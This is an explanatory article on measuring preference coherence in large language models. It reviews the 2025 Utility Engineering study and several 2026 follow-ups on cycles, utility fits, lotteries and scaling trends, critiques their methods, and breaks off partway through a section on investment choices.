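# Extrapolating scaling trends in preference coherence to far more capable AI systems

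## What does it mean for an AI's preferences to be coherent?

Preference coherence is the degree to which a set of choices fits together without contradiction. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have a model choose between outcomes in many pairs, then check whether all the choices could come from a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the choices of more capable models come closer to a single ranking. Later studies partly confirm and partly dispute this finding.

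If preferences keep growing more coherent as models improve, AI systems far more capable than today's should have settled values, meaning a stable ranking of outcomes that steers what they do. This matters to anyone who thinks AI systems might one day succeed humanity and make most of the decisions that shape the future. A default successor is a far more capable AI produced by continuing current development without special effort to choose its values. If such a system would have coherent values, it makes sense to ask what they would be and perhaps look for early versions of them in present models. Otherwise, the question may not have an answer. Coherence doesn't determine what a system values, since a perfectly coherent ranking can put any outcome at the top.

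### Preferences, rankings and utility

To prefer X to Y is to favour X when comparing the two. Philosophers disagree about what preferences are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and some of them hold that machines only behave in ways an observer can interpret as choice. Behaviourists hold that preferences are patterns of choice. Functionalists define preferences by their role in weighing options and producing action, which would allow machines to have them.

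Most work on language models uses a minimal definition of preference, which is all that coherence requires. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and takes no position on whether models experience anything. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) likewise uses the term to mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering produced its choices.

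Preferences are coherent in the strict sense when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or ranks the two equal. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who instead prefers C to A has a preference cycle, which violates transitivity.

Even a careful agent can violate either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where it is doubtful that an agent must have any ranking at all. Cycles can arise when different features stand out in different comparisons. A buyer might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks. According to the money pump, the best-known argument that cycles are irrational,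 such a buyer would pay to trade round the cycle and end up with the original car and less money.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite list of outcomes, a utility function can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. If a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 100, because only the order of the numbers matters here. Saying that a model "has a utility function" therefore means only that its choices are consistent with a single ranking, whether or not anything inside the model computes with such numbers.

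### Lotteries and expected utility

The order of outcomes isn't enough to rank gambles over them. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and it looks better.

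Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, fixed the distances between outcomes by using lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok must then sit at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The general rule is the expected utility property:

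U(L) = E[U(o)]

Here L is a lottery, o stands for the outcomes it might produce, and E is the average weighted by their probabilities.

This requires more than completeness and transitivity, because a chooser could rank every certain outcome without a cycle and still value lotteries erratically. To test it on a language model, Mazeika and colleagues score a lottery from the model's choices, as they do any other outcome, and compare that score with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' scores. If the model's choices put Amsterdam at 0, Cardiff at 1 and the traveller's lottery at 0.6, the lottery's score is 0.15 away from its expected value.

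### Asking the question

The standard method is forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, with no option to decline. In the version Mazeika and colleagues use, the prompt describes two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and the model must reply with only the letter A or B to show which it would prefer. A list of 500 outcomes yields 124,750 pairs, so they query only some of them, focusing on pairs whose scores look close and outcomes that have had few comparisons so far.

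A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference, because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Most of the experiments therefore repeat each prompt ten times and also swap the order of the options. If each order gets ten answers and the model picks a kayak over the other option in 15 of the 20, its estimated probability of choosing the kayak is 75%.

Swapping the order of the options is meant to correct for position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second option regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this bias is often how a model expresses indifference when the format has no option for it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was offered a choice between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the constant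 "A" into a 50–50 split, which seems a fair description of a model near its point of indifference.

Wang and colleagues handle the same behaviour differently. They estimate position bias separately and remove it from their preference scores, but they leave it in when they count cycles because they consider contradictory choices incoherent whatever the cause. This decision matters because the bias can be very large. On a set of professional work tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1.

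Forced choice also makes completeness awkward to measure. If preference just means choice, and the model has to choose, then completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for revealed preference theory in economics. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, meaning how far a model's choice probabilities lie from 50%. This proxy is imperfect because a chooser who ranks many pairs as exactly equal has complete preferences by the textbook definition but would score low.

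### Turning choices into scores

Real choice data nearly always contain some contradictions, so researchers fit a random utility model, a statistical model in which each choice compares fixed scores plus random noise. In the Thurstonian model, each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

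where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose x scores 1 higher than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances add up to 1, the square root of 1 is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Raise each variance to 2 and the same gap yields only Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with one score θ per outcome and no separate variances:

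P(x ≻ y) = exp(θ(x)) / (exp(θ(x)) + exp(θ(y)))

A gap of 1 here gives a win rate of about 73%. The two models use different units, so their raw gaps aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues use Bradley–Terry and report scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of comparisons.

Both kinds of score show how far apart two outcomes are, as well as which ranks higher. The distance comes from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over the other, not from choices between lotteries, so an outcome that the model picks almost every time scores far above the alternative. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that these distances also predict how the model values lotteries, so the expected utility property needs a separate test.

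The fitting procedure returns utility scores for any data, including coin flips, so the scores alone are no evidence of coherence. The evidence is how well they predict choices not used in the fitting. Accuracy on those choices is about 50% when answers are random and can be close to 100% when they follow one strict ranking.

### Counting cycles

Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, give a more direct measure. Three outcomes make three pairs, and each pair can go two ways, which gives eight possible patterns. Six are ordinary rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction, so a model that chooses at random between the outcomes in each pair will produce a cycle 25% of the time. That is the baseline for judging any reported cycle rate. A rate of 10% is well below it, but is still 40% of the rate that random choice would produce.

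Cycle rates between zero and 25% can arise when a model has a strict ranking but sometimes answers wrongly. Suppose it ranks three options and gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle in one direction requires an error on one specific pair and no others, which has probability e(1 − e)². A cycle in the other direction requires errors on both of the other pairs but not on that one, which has probability e²(1 − e). The sum simplifies to e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces cycles 9% of the time, and a cycle rate of 1% implies errors on roughly 1% of pairs. Actual error rates are unlikely to be the same for every pair, since models make more errors on close calls than on easy ones.

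A model that is indifferent among three outcomes has coherent preferences, because ties are allowed. But if it is forced to choose between each pair, it may pick at random, and its choices will then form a cycle a quarter of the time. This is a weakness in the measure, because a falling cycle rate can reflect fewer ties as well as fewer contradictions.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the remaining cycles are noise around one ranking, using seven openly available models and four sets of comparisons. If all items carry the same kind of noise, a random utility model implies that a language model that favours A over B and B over C should favour A over C at least as strongly as it favours A over B or B over C. They found violations too large for chance in nearly all cases, and the violations persisted when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS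 20B chose which person a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

This refutes the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues only in part. Their model can violate the inequality because it allows outcomes to have different variances. But it cannot produce a cycle among majority choices, such as the one in the car example, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such patterns come from a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, much as voters with consistent views can produce a circular majority. On that account, a model's preferences could be incoherent in aggregate and still have a good deal of structure.

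Coherence could also mean more than transitivity and utility fit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separately test six properties, including completeness, transitivity and continuity (whether choices shift smoothly as the options do). The models they studied did well on transitivity, but their choices could still depend on economically irrelevant features of how the menu presented the options, a difference that simply calling the models "coherent" would hide.

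### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a model says it would prefer when asked about outcomes it will not face, such as receiving a kayak. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must then carry out the choice. Mazeika and colleagues mainly study stated preferences, while Wang and colleagues study revealed ones. In the latter study, the model picks one of two questions or tasks and then has to answer or perform it. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but the model isn't told this before it chooses.

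Economists often use "revealed preference" more loosely, for any preference inferred from observed choices. The narrower sense, which covers only choices with real consequences, is more useful here because people's answers to hypothetical questions differ from what they do when something is at stake, and models' answers may too. But an experimenter can make a model sort a list or write a metaphor, and cannot make global poverty fall because the model chose that outcome. The outcomes that matter most for a successor's values are mostly like this, so they can be studied only through stated preferences.

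### Scale, capability and generation

A report of a trend in coherence should also state whether coherence is changing with scale, capability or generation. Scale is a model's size or training compute, and capability is its performance on benchmarks. Generation is its place in the sequence of releases, which partly reflects the training methods developers favoured at the time. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence emerges with scale, but their main plots show it against capability, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Many newer models score near the top of MMLU, so Wang and colleagues instead use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of harder benchmarks.

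A smaller model can be much more capable than a larger one. Among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B, with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), scores 14 on the index. Qwen3.5 27B, a newer model with well under half as many parameters, scores 37. Unlike the Llama model, it also runs in a reasoning mode, writing out intermediate thinking before it answers.

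Capability and model generation are much harder to separate. Wang and colleagues recomputed their trends against six other measures, one of which was release date, and 14 of their 15 correlations kept the same sign on all six. They reasonably take this as a sign that the results don't depend on their choice of index. But it also means that, in this sample, "more capable models are more coherent" and "newer models are more coherent" fit the data similarly well. The difference matters a lot for extrapolation. If capability itself makes preferences more coherent, more capable future models should show the effect too. If the cause is how developers did post-training (the stage that shapes a text predictor into an assistant or agent) over a few years, the trend will last only as long as they keep doing it that way.

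## What did the 2025 study linking coherence to scale find?

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They compared 23 language models and found that the more capable ones chose more decisively and had fewer cycles in their preferences. A utility function also predicted the more capable models' choices better than those of the less capable ones.

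### Earlier hints

A few studies from 2024 had already found similar trends, though they measured somewhat different things. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about economic rationality, including transitivity. Scores rose strongly with model size, and models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. But every question had a single correct answer, so a high score shows that a model can work out what a rational agent would choose, not that its own choices are consistent with one another.

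Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, came closer to testing models' own views. They asked about more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, and measured how much the answers shifted when they reworded a question, translated it, asked a related one or asked for an open-ended reply. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as human participants, while most of the smaller ones showed position bias. Moore and colleagues didn't test whether consistency grows with size, because the smaller models had trouble formatting their answers. Base models, which have had no post-training, were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions.

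*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports a narrower comparison, in which Llama 3 70B answered more consistently than Llama 3 8B across five paraphrases of each dilemma.

### The design

The 500 outcomes in the 2025 study are one-line descriptions of the state of the world. Some are personal, such as receiving a horse or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are public events, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a few concern AI itself, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

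The researchers ask each language model to compare every outcome with two others picked at random, and they fit a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then add 500 pairs at a time, mostly pairs whose outcomes the fitted model rates nearly equal, and refit after each batch until they have 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. At 20 answers per pair, each language model gives roughly 180,000 answers.

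The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. With about nine pairs per parameter, it is not guaranteed to work well. Mazeika and colleagues test it on randomly drawn pairs that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean. Random pairs include many lopsided comparisons, such as a horse against an asteroid impact, so they are an easier test than the close comparisons that dominate the fitting data.

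The researchers report using 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, but their appendix lists 28 open models. All of them are chat models, so they have been through post-training. The study therefore can't show whether the coherence comes from learning to predict text or from the later training, and the finding by Moore and colleagues about base models gives reason to ask which it is.

### More decisive choices, fewer cycles, better fit

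Most of the results are correlations between a measure of coherence and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the models fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Measure | More coherent when | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in choices | higher | 0.873 |
| Probability of a cycle (log scale) | lower | −0.787 |
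| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | higher | 0.756 |
| Expected utility error, stated probabilities | lower | −0.874 |
| Expected utility error, unstated probabilities | lower | −0.676 |
| Instrumentality error, realistic probabilities | lower | −0.556 |
| Instrumentality error, unrealistic probabilities | (control) | 0.134 |
| Open-ended answers that match the top-ranked option | higher | 0.873 |

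Average confidence, the proxy for completeness, is the share of the 20 answers that go to the more popular outcome, averaged over all the pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3%. The effective baseline is 58.7%, the score of a simulated model that answers at random, because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. A model that always answers "A", whatever the order, scores only 50%. The researchers found this position bias less often in larger models, so part of the rise in confidence must come from its decline. They acknowledge that decisive choices could still form a random arrangement.

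To check for that, they sample sets of three outcomes and look for cycles. They report that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, but the only figure they give for a named model is higher, at about 2.5% for GPT-4o (−1.61 on their logarithmic scale). If GPT-4o had a strict ranking and the same error rate on every pair, an error rate of roughly 2.5% would produce that many cycles. Random answers score −0.484, or about 33%, which is more than the 25% expected from random strict choices, possibly because of how the count handles ties. GPT-4o's rate is far below both figures.

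Accuracy on held-out pairs is the most demanding of these three measures because thousands of choices must agree with one ranking, whereas a cycle count involves only three outcomes at a time. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for random answers. The plot of all the models covers 65% to 100%, so even the least coherent model did much better than chance.

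The correlation with MMLU accuracy is weaker here than for confidence or cycles, at 0.756, and accounts for about 57% of the variation between models. If the 23 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.50 to 0.89.

### Reading utilities from activations

The researchers trained linear probes to look for something inside the model that corresponds to the scores fitted to its choices. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Here, the language model read one outcome at a time, and the probe predicted that outcome's mean utility and variance. The researchers then checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

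The probe's accuracy was near chance for Llama 3.2 1B and higher for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.3 70B, it came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. In a second comparison, which added two Qwen models, the probe's error was lower in later layers and in larger models.

The probe is applied to the model's activations for one outcome at a time, so information about how the outcome ranks must already be present when the model processes the description. That makes it harder to argue that the ranking is a by-product of the A-or-B format. However, the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the choices would change, so it's unclear whether the model uses this information to choose. The poor result for the 1B model is also hard to interpret, because a probe has less to find when a model's choices are less orderly.

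### Lotteries

The researchers next tested whether the utilities behave as expected utility theory requires when outcomes are uncertain. In "standard lotteries", the prompt states the probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The average gap between a lottery's score and its expected value shrinks as MMLU accuracy rises, one of the strongest correlations in the study.

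The gaps in the plot range from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, on a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3. Even for the best models, a typical lottery's score is off by around 5% of the scale. Models come closer to satisfying the expected utility property as they improve, but they don't satisfy it exactly.

A capable model might do well on standard lotteries by simple arithmetic, because the prompt supplies all the numbers. Implicit lotteries leave out the probabilities, so the model has to supply them itself. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a gamble over which Democrat it would be. If a model scores two possible winners at 1 and 2 and considers them equally likely, it should score a Democratic win at 1.5.

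The gap shrinks here too, though the correlation is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models build their expectations about events into their utilities rather than only plugging numbers into a formula. That may be right, but a model could also produce a small gap without weighing any probabilities. If it scored a Democratic win by its general impression of Democratic politicians, that score would land near the average of its scores for the candidates.

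### Means and ends

An agent with goals should value some things because of what they lead to. The researchers test for this with 20 small Markov processes, models in which one state leads to another with fixed probabilities. Each process has two starting states and two final states. In one example, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

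If promotion is worth 1 and burnout is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and not working should be worth 0.2. In general, the value of a starting state s is

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) R(s′)

where s′ stands for the possible final states, P(s′ | s) is the probability of reaching each one from s, and R(s′) is its reward. The researchers find the rewards that best reproduce the language model's own utilities for these states, and they call the remaining error the instrumentality loss. It is a fairly forgiving test. There are two rewards to adjust and four utilities to match, so each process leaves only two numbers that could come out wrong.

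The loss falls as MMLU accuracy rises, though the correlation of −0.556 is the weakest of the study's main structural results. As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, for instance with hard work making promotion less likely, and the trend disappeared. They also describe the losses in the control as much higher, but the two plots cover similar ranges, about 0.1 to 0.6 with realistic probabilities and 0.15 to 0.5 with unrealistic ones, so the missing trend is the clearer difference.

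The control shows that this kind of value function does not fit every set of preferences equally well. It is weaker evidence that the models value means for the sake of ends. A model that had only learned from human writing that hard work is good would also show a good fit when hard work pays off and a poor fit when it backfires.

### Open-ended answers

All the results so far come from utilities that the researchers fitted to forced choices. They also asked the model open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. They had separately obtained utilities for all the possible answers, and they measured how often the model named the one with the highest utility.

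The largest models' answers matched their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. How good these scores are depends on the number of options per question. With ten options, for example, random picks would match 10% of the time, so 60% would be a strong result, though up to four in ten answers would still differ from the model's top-ranked option.

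This experiment shows that the rankings carry over to a different format. If the utilities were only an artefact of asking for "A" or "B", they should not predict free text. However, knowledge could account for part of the trend. A small model may not know which paintings hang in the museum, and it would score badly whatever its preferences were. The fire is also hypothetical, so the model is only saying what it would do.

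### What "scale" means in these results

The trends that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to scale are relationships with MMLU accuracy, except for the probe results, which compare named models. Ranking their models by size would give a different order. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B scores higher on MMLU than Llama 2 13B, which is almost nine times larger but more than a year older.

MMLU accuracy also can't go above 100%, and the plots already cover 50% to 90%, so a straight line through the points can't be extended much further. A model slightly better than GPT-4o and one vastly better could both score around 95%, and the line would predict the same coherence for both. MMLU is therefore a reasonable way to order the models of 2023 and 2024, but a poor basis for predicting the coherence of far more capable ones.

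Many of the models are also closely related. Of the 28 open models in the appendix, 14 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and 9 to Meta's Llama series, and three of the five proprietary models are OpenAI's. Models in the same series share much of their training data and many of their methods. Counting each one as a separate data point in the correlation overstates the evidence, so the range of 0.50 to 0.89 above is probably too narrow.

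The sample includes Qwen2.5 models, which allow a cleaner test of size. The series comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with broadly similar training. If utility fit rose steadily within the series, size would be a more plausible cause than changes in how developers train their models. The headline correlations pool all the series, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training changes.

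### Robustness checks

Small changes of wording can have large effects on a language model's answers, so it matters whether the fitted utilities survive them. The researchers varied five things:

- the language of the question (English and six others)
- capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the phrasing, such as asking which option the model would select instead of which it prefers
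- the labels on the options, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2" in place of "A" and "B"
- the context, by placing the question after a long, unrelated software-engineering task

They refitted the utilities under each variation and found that the resulting sets of scores were highly correlated in every case, far more than randomly generated utilities were. They also revealed the software task in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes, which barely changed. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also made almost no difference, and the correlations were above 0.99. The number of repeated answers per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

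These checks are reassuring about the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but they don't cover the weakest models, which would probably be the most sensitive to wording. Some of the low coherence measured in those models may therefore reflect trouble with the particular prompt. Two sets of utilities can also be highly correlated even if they rank many pairs of outcomes with nearly equal scores in opposite orders.

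Option order needed separate treatment because it clearly affects the answers, and the direction varies by model. On close calls, GPT-4o leaned towards "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B". Across many models, averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices. This improvement fits the researchers' view that the bias expresses indifference, but averaging would also help if the bias were just a nuisance that affected close calls the most.

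The paper also lists as a limitation that its prompts don't specify the current state of the world, so each model has to assume one. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might give a low score to "cancer has been cured" because that outcome would change nothing. This mostly affects comparisons between models, because one model's choices can still be perfectly consistent with each other if it assumes the same thing each time.

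### What the researchers concluded

In the February version, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models form coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale, "suggesting the emergence of genuine internal utilities". They dropped the word "genuine" from the conference version but kept the rest. An overview figure in the paper goes further by contrasting an existing view, that AI preferences are random and meaningless, with the new finding that "AIs are acquiring their own goals and values".

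The measurements are strong evidence against the first of these views. If preferences were random, one set of scores would not predict 92% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, and the preferences would not stay the same in seven languages. The experiments do not establish the second view, that these models have acquired goals of their own. They measured answers to hypothetical questions and found that a single ranking summarises the answers better in models with higher MMLU scores. The second view also requires that the ranking guide what the models do. Only the probes and the open-ended questions bear on this, and both are indirect. The paper also reports which outcomes the models rank highly and how retraining changed one model's ranking, but neither result shows that the ranking guides behaviour.

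The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* extended the argument to future models, reasoning that if current models already have structured preferences, more advanced ones "may display even stronger forms of goal-directed behavior". Nearly all the models in the study came out between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and none has a reasoning mode, so this forecast concerns systems quite unlike the ones the trend is based on.

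## Do newer models and other tests show the same trend?

Three studies from mid-2026 tested newer models, and their results seem at first to disagree. One had models carry out whatever they chose, and the more capable models had fewer preference cycles, as in the 2025 study. Another gradually improved one of the two options, and a model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a far more capable OpenAI model. The third offered choices between investments, and even small models were almost perfectly transitive.

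### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers, with scores from 12 to 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Two of their experiments measure coherence, one using questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and the other using tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work.

The Quora set has ten categories of 20 questions, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The test paired each question only with its counterpart in each of the other nine categories, which gives 900 pairs and 2,400 sets of three per model. Any cycle therefore involves three different kinds of question, and the models never chose between two similar questions, where cycles are probably more common. The models also seem to have answered each pair only once, whereas Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, so chance must account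 for some of the cycles.

On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have lower cycle rates. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. If the 20 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.86 to −0.32.

Wang and colleagues also measured preference strength, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%, with position bias removed. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each option wins once and loses once, so the fitted scores are equal and the strength is zero, however firmly the model made each choice. Strength therefore partly measures coherence. It also rose with capability, with correlations of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the occupational tasks.

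The trend in cycles is less certain because it depends partly on models with a strong position bias. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose bias reached 200 Elo points, enough to make a model pick the favoured position about 76% of the time when the options are otherwise equal. On Quora, this removed six models. The correlation weakened to −0.60 but was still significant, while the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant (p = 0.13). On the occupational tasks, the exclusion removed seven models, and the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is not significant (p = 0.42).

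Wang and colleagues accept that weak models with strong biases could have inflated the occupational result. They still consider the unfiltered figures more representative, because they count any contradiction as incoherence. That seems reasonable for describing how a model chooses overall, but the figures are less convincing as evidence that values become more settled, because a model could stop favouring the first option without its values changing.

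The filtered result doesn't rule out the trend either. With only 13 models left, the confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which includes both no trend and one as strong as the Quora trend. Five of the seven excluded models also score 24 or less on the index. Removing them narrows the range of capability, which tends to weaken any correlation.

### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. They ask whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

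They turned each outcome they took from the 2025 study into a "ladder" of seven steps. The original outcome is the middle step, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by varying a single property, such as the quality of a generator. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. Each tested model compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, answering 20 times per pair, 10 with each option listed first. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model preferred each step of one ladder to one statement.

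The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never go down:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

p₁ is how often the model chooses the worst step, and p₇ is how often it chooses the best. A curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes. If the fifth value is 0.45 instead of 0.65, the curve fails, because the model chooses the fifth step less often than the fourth even though the fifth is better.

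Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. These are some of the individual scores:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | no such mode |
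| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | no such mode |

Coherence in this sense doesn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scores higher than the larger standard model in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B scores about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, although the two models are at opposite ends of Wang and colleagues' list, with index scores of 12 and 57.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning makes a bigger difference than size. It adds 33 points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the standard model, and Nano with reasoning scores higher than the standard model without it. But of the other three models that ran in both settings, two gained only 4 and 2 points, and one lost 9. The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time, so the prompt may account for some of the change.

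### What a curve has to do to pass

A flat curve passes, because it never goes down. This may inflate the pass rate of Opus 4.6, whose average win rate hardly changes from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Ajayi and colleagues also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of Opus's curves had one, the lowest rate in the study, yet 80.1% passed, so at least 22% passed without a significant trend. If passing also required such a trend, Opus's pass rate could be at most 58.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B's could be as high as 60.0%.

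A flat curve gives hardly any evidence for or against coherence. A coherent model could produce one if it cared much more about poverty than about generators, because it should then choose lower poverty however good the generator is. Opus does recognise the improvements, since it chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 98% of the time when it compared them directly. But a model that always answers "A" would also produce a flat curve and get a perfect score, because the experiment uses both orders and each step would win exactly half its comparisons.

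Flat curves may also account for some of the gain from reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the share of curves without a significant trend from 22.8% to 33.7% in the standard GPT-5.4, and raised it in Mini and Nano too. Flat curves probably don't explain the whole gain, because reasoning also made all three models' choices easier to predict from the ladder step.

At the other extreme, one small dip fails the whole curve, even a drop from 0.50 to 0.45, which is a single answer out of 20. Most failing curves must be close to passing, because the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction accounts for 93% of the variation on average. The ladders could also cause some of the dips. In one check, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and it clearly approved every step in only 9 of the 146 ladders. Another 115 had inconclusive verdicts, and the researchers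 kept those unless they failed a different check. The researchers acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score in the study, 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version. This gap is weak evidence that post-training creates coherence, because the researchers scored the base model from its internal probabilities instead of 20 discrete answers. Exact ties are much rarer with such fine-grained numbers, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

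### Investments and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* covers a narrower kind of choice. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios at a time, described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models replied with a single letter, without reasoning first. Before testing transitivity, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

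They looked at sets of three portfolios in which two of a model's choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and counted how often the third choice was consistent with the chain (A over C). Random answers would be consistent half the time. Eleven of the models were consistent at least 95.7% of the time, and the exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, was consistent 85.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B both reached 99.4%, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Because small models already score this close to the maximum, more capable ones can't score much higher on this measure.

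This is probably because the problem is simple. Scoring each portfolio by its return minus a fixed penalty for risk can never produce a cycle of preferences. A formula of this kind accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the preference scores that Buchanan and Foster read from inside the seven open models. A model could apply such a rule consistently and still be inconsistent when weighing a human life against a work of art.

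The same models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an inferior third option should not change the odds between the first two. If a model chooses A over B by 3 to 1, it should still favour A by 3 to 1 when the menu also includes a portfolio C that is worse than both. The score is

I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

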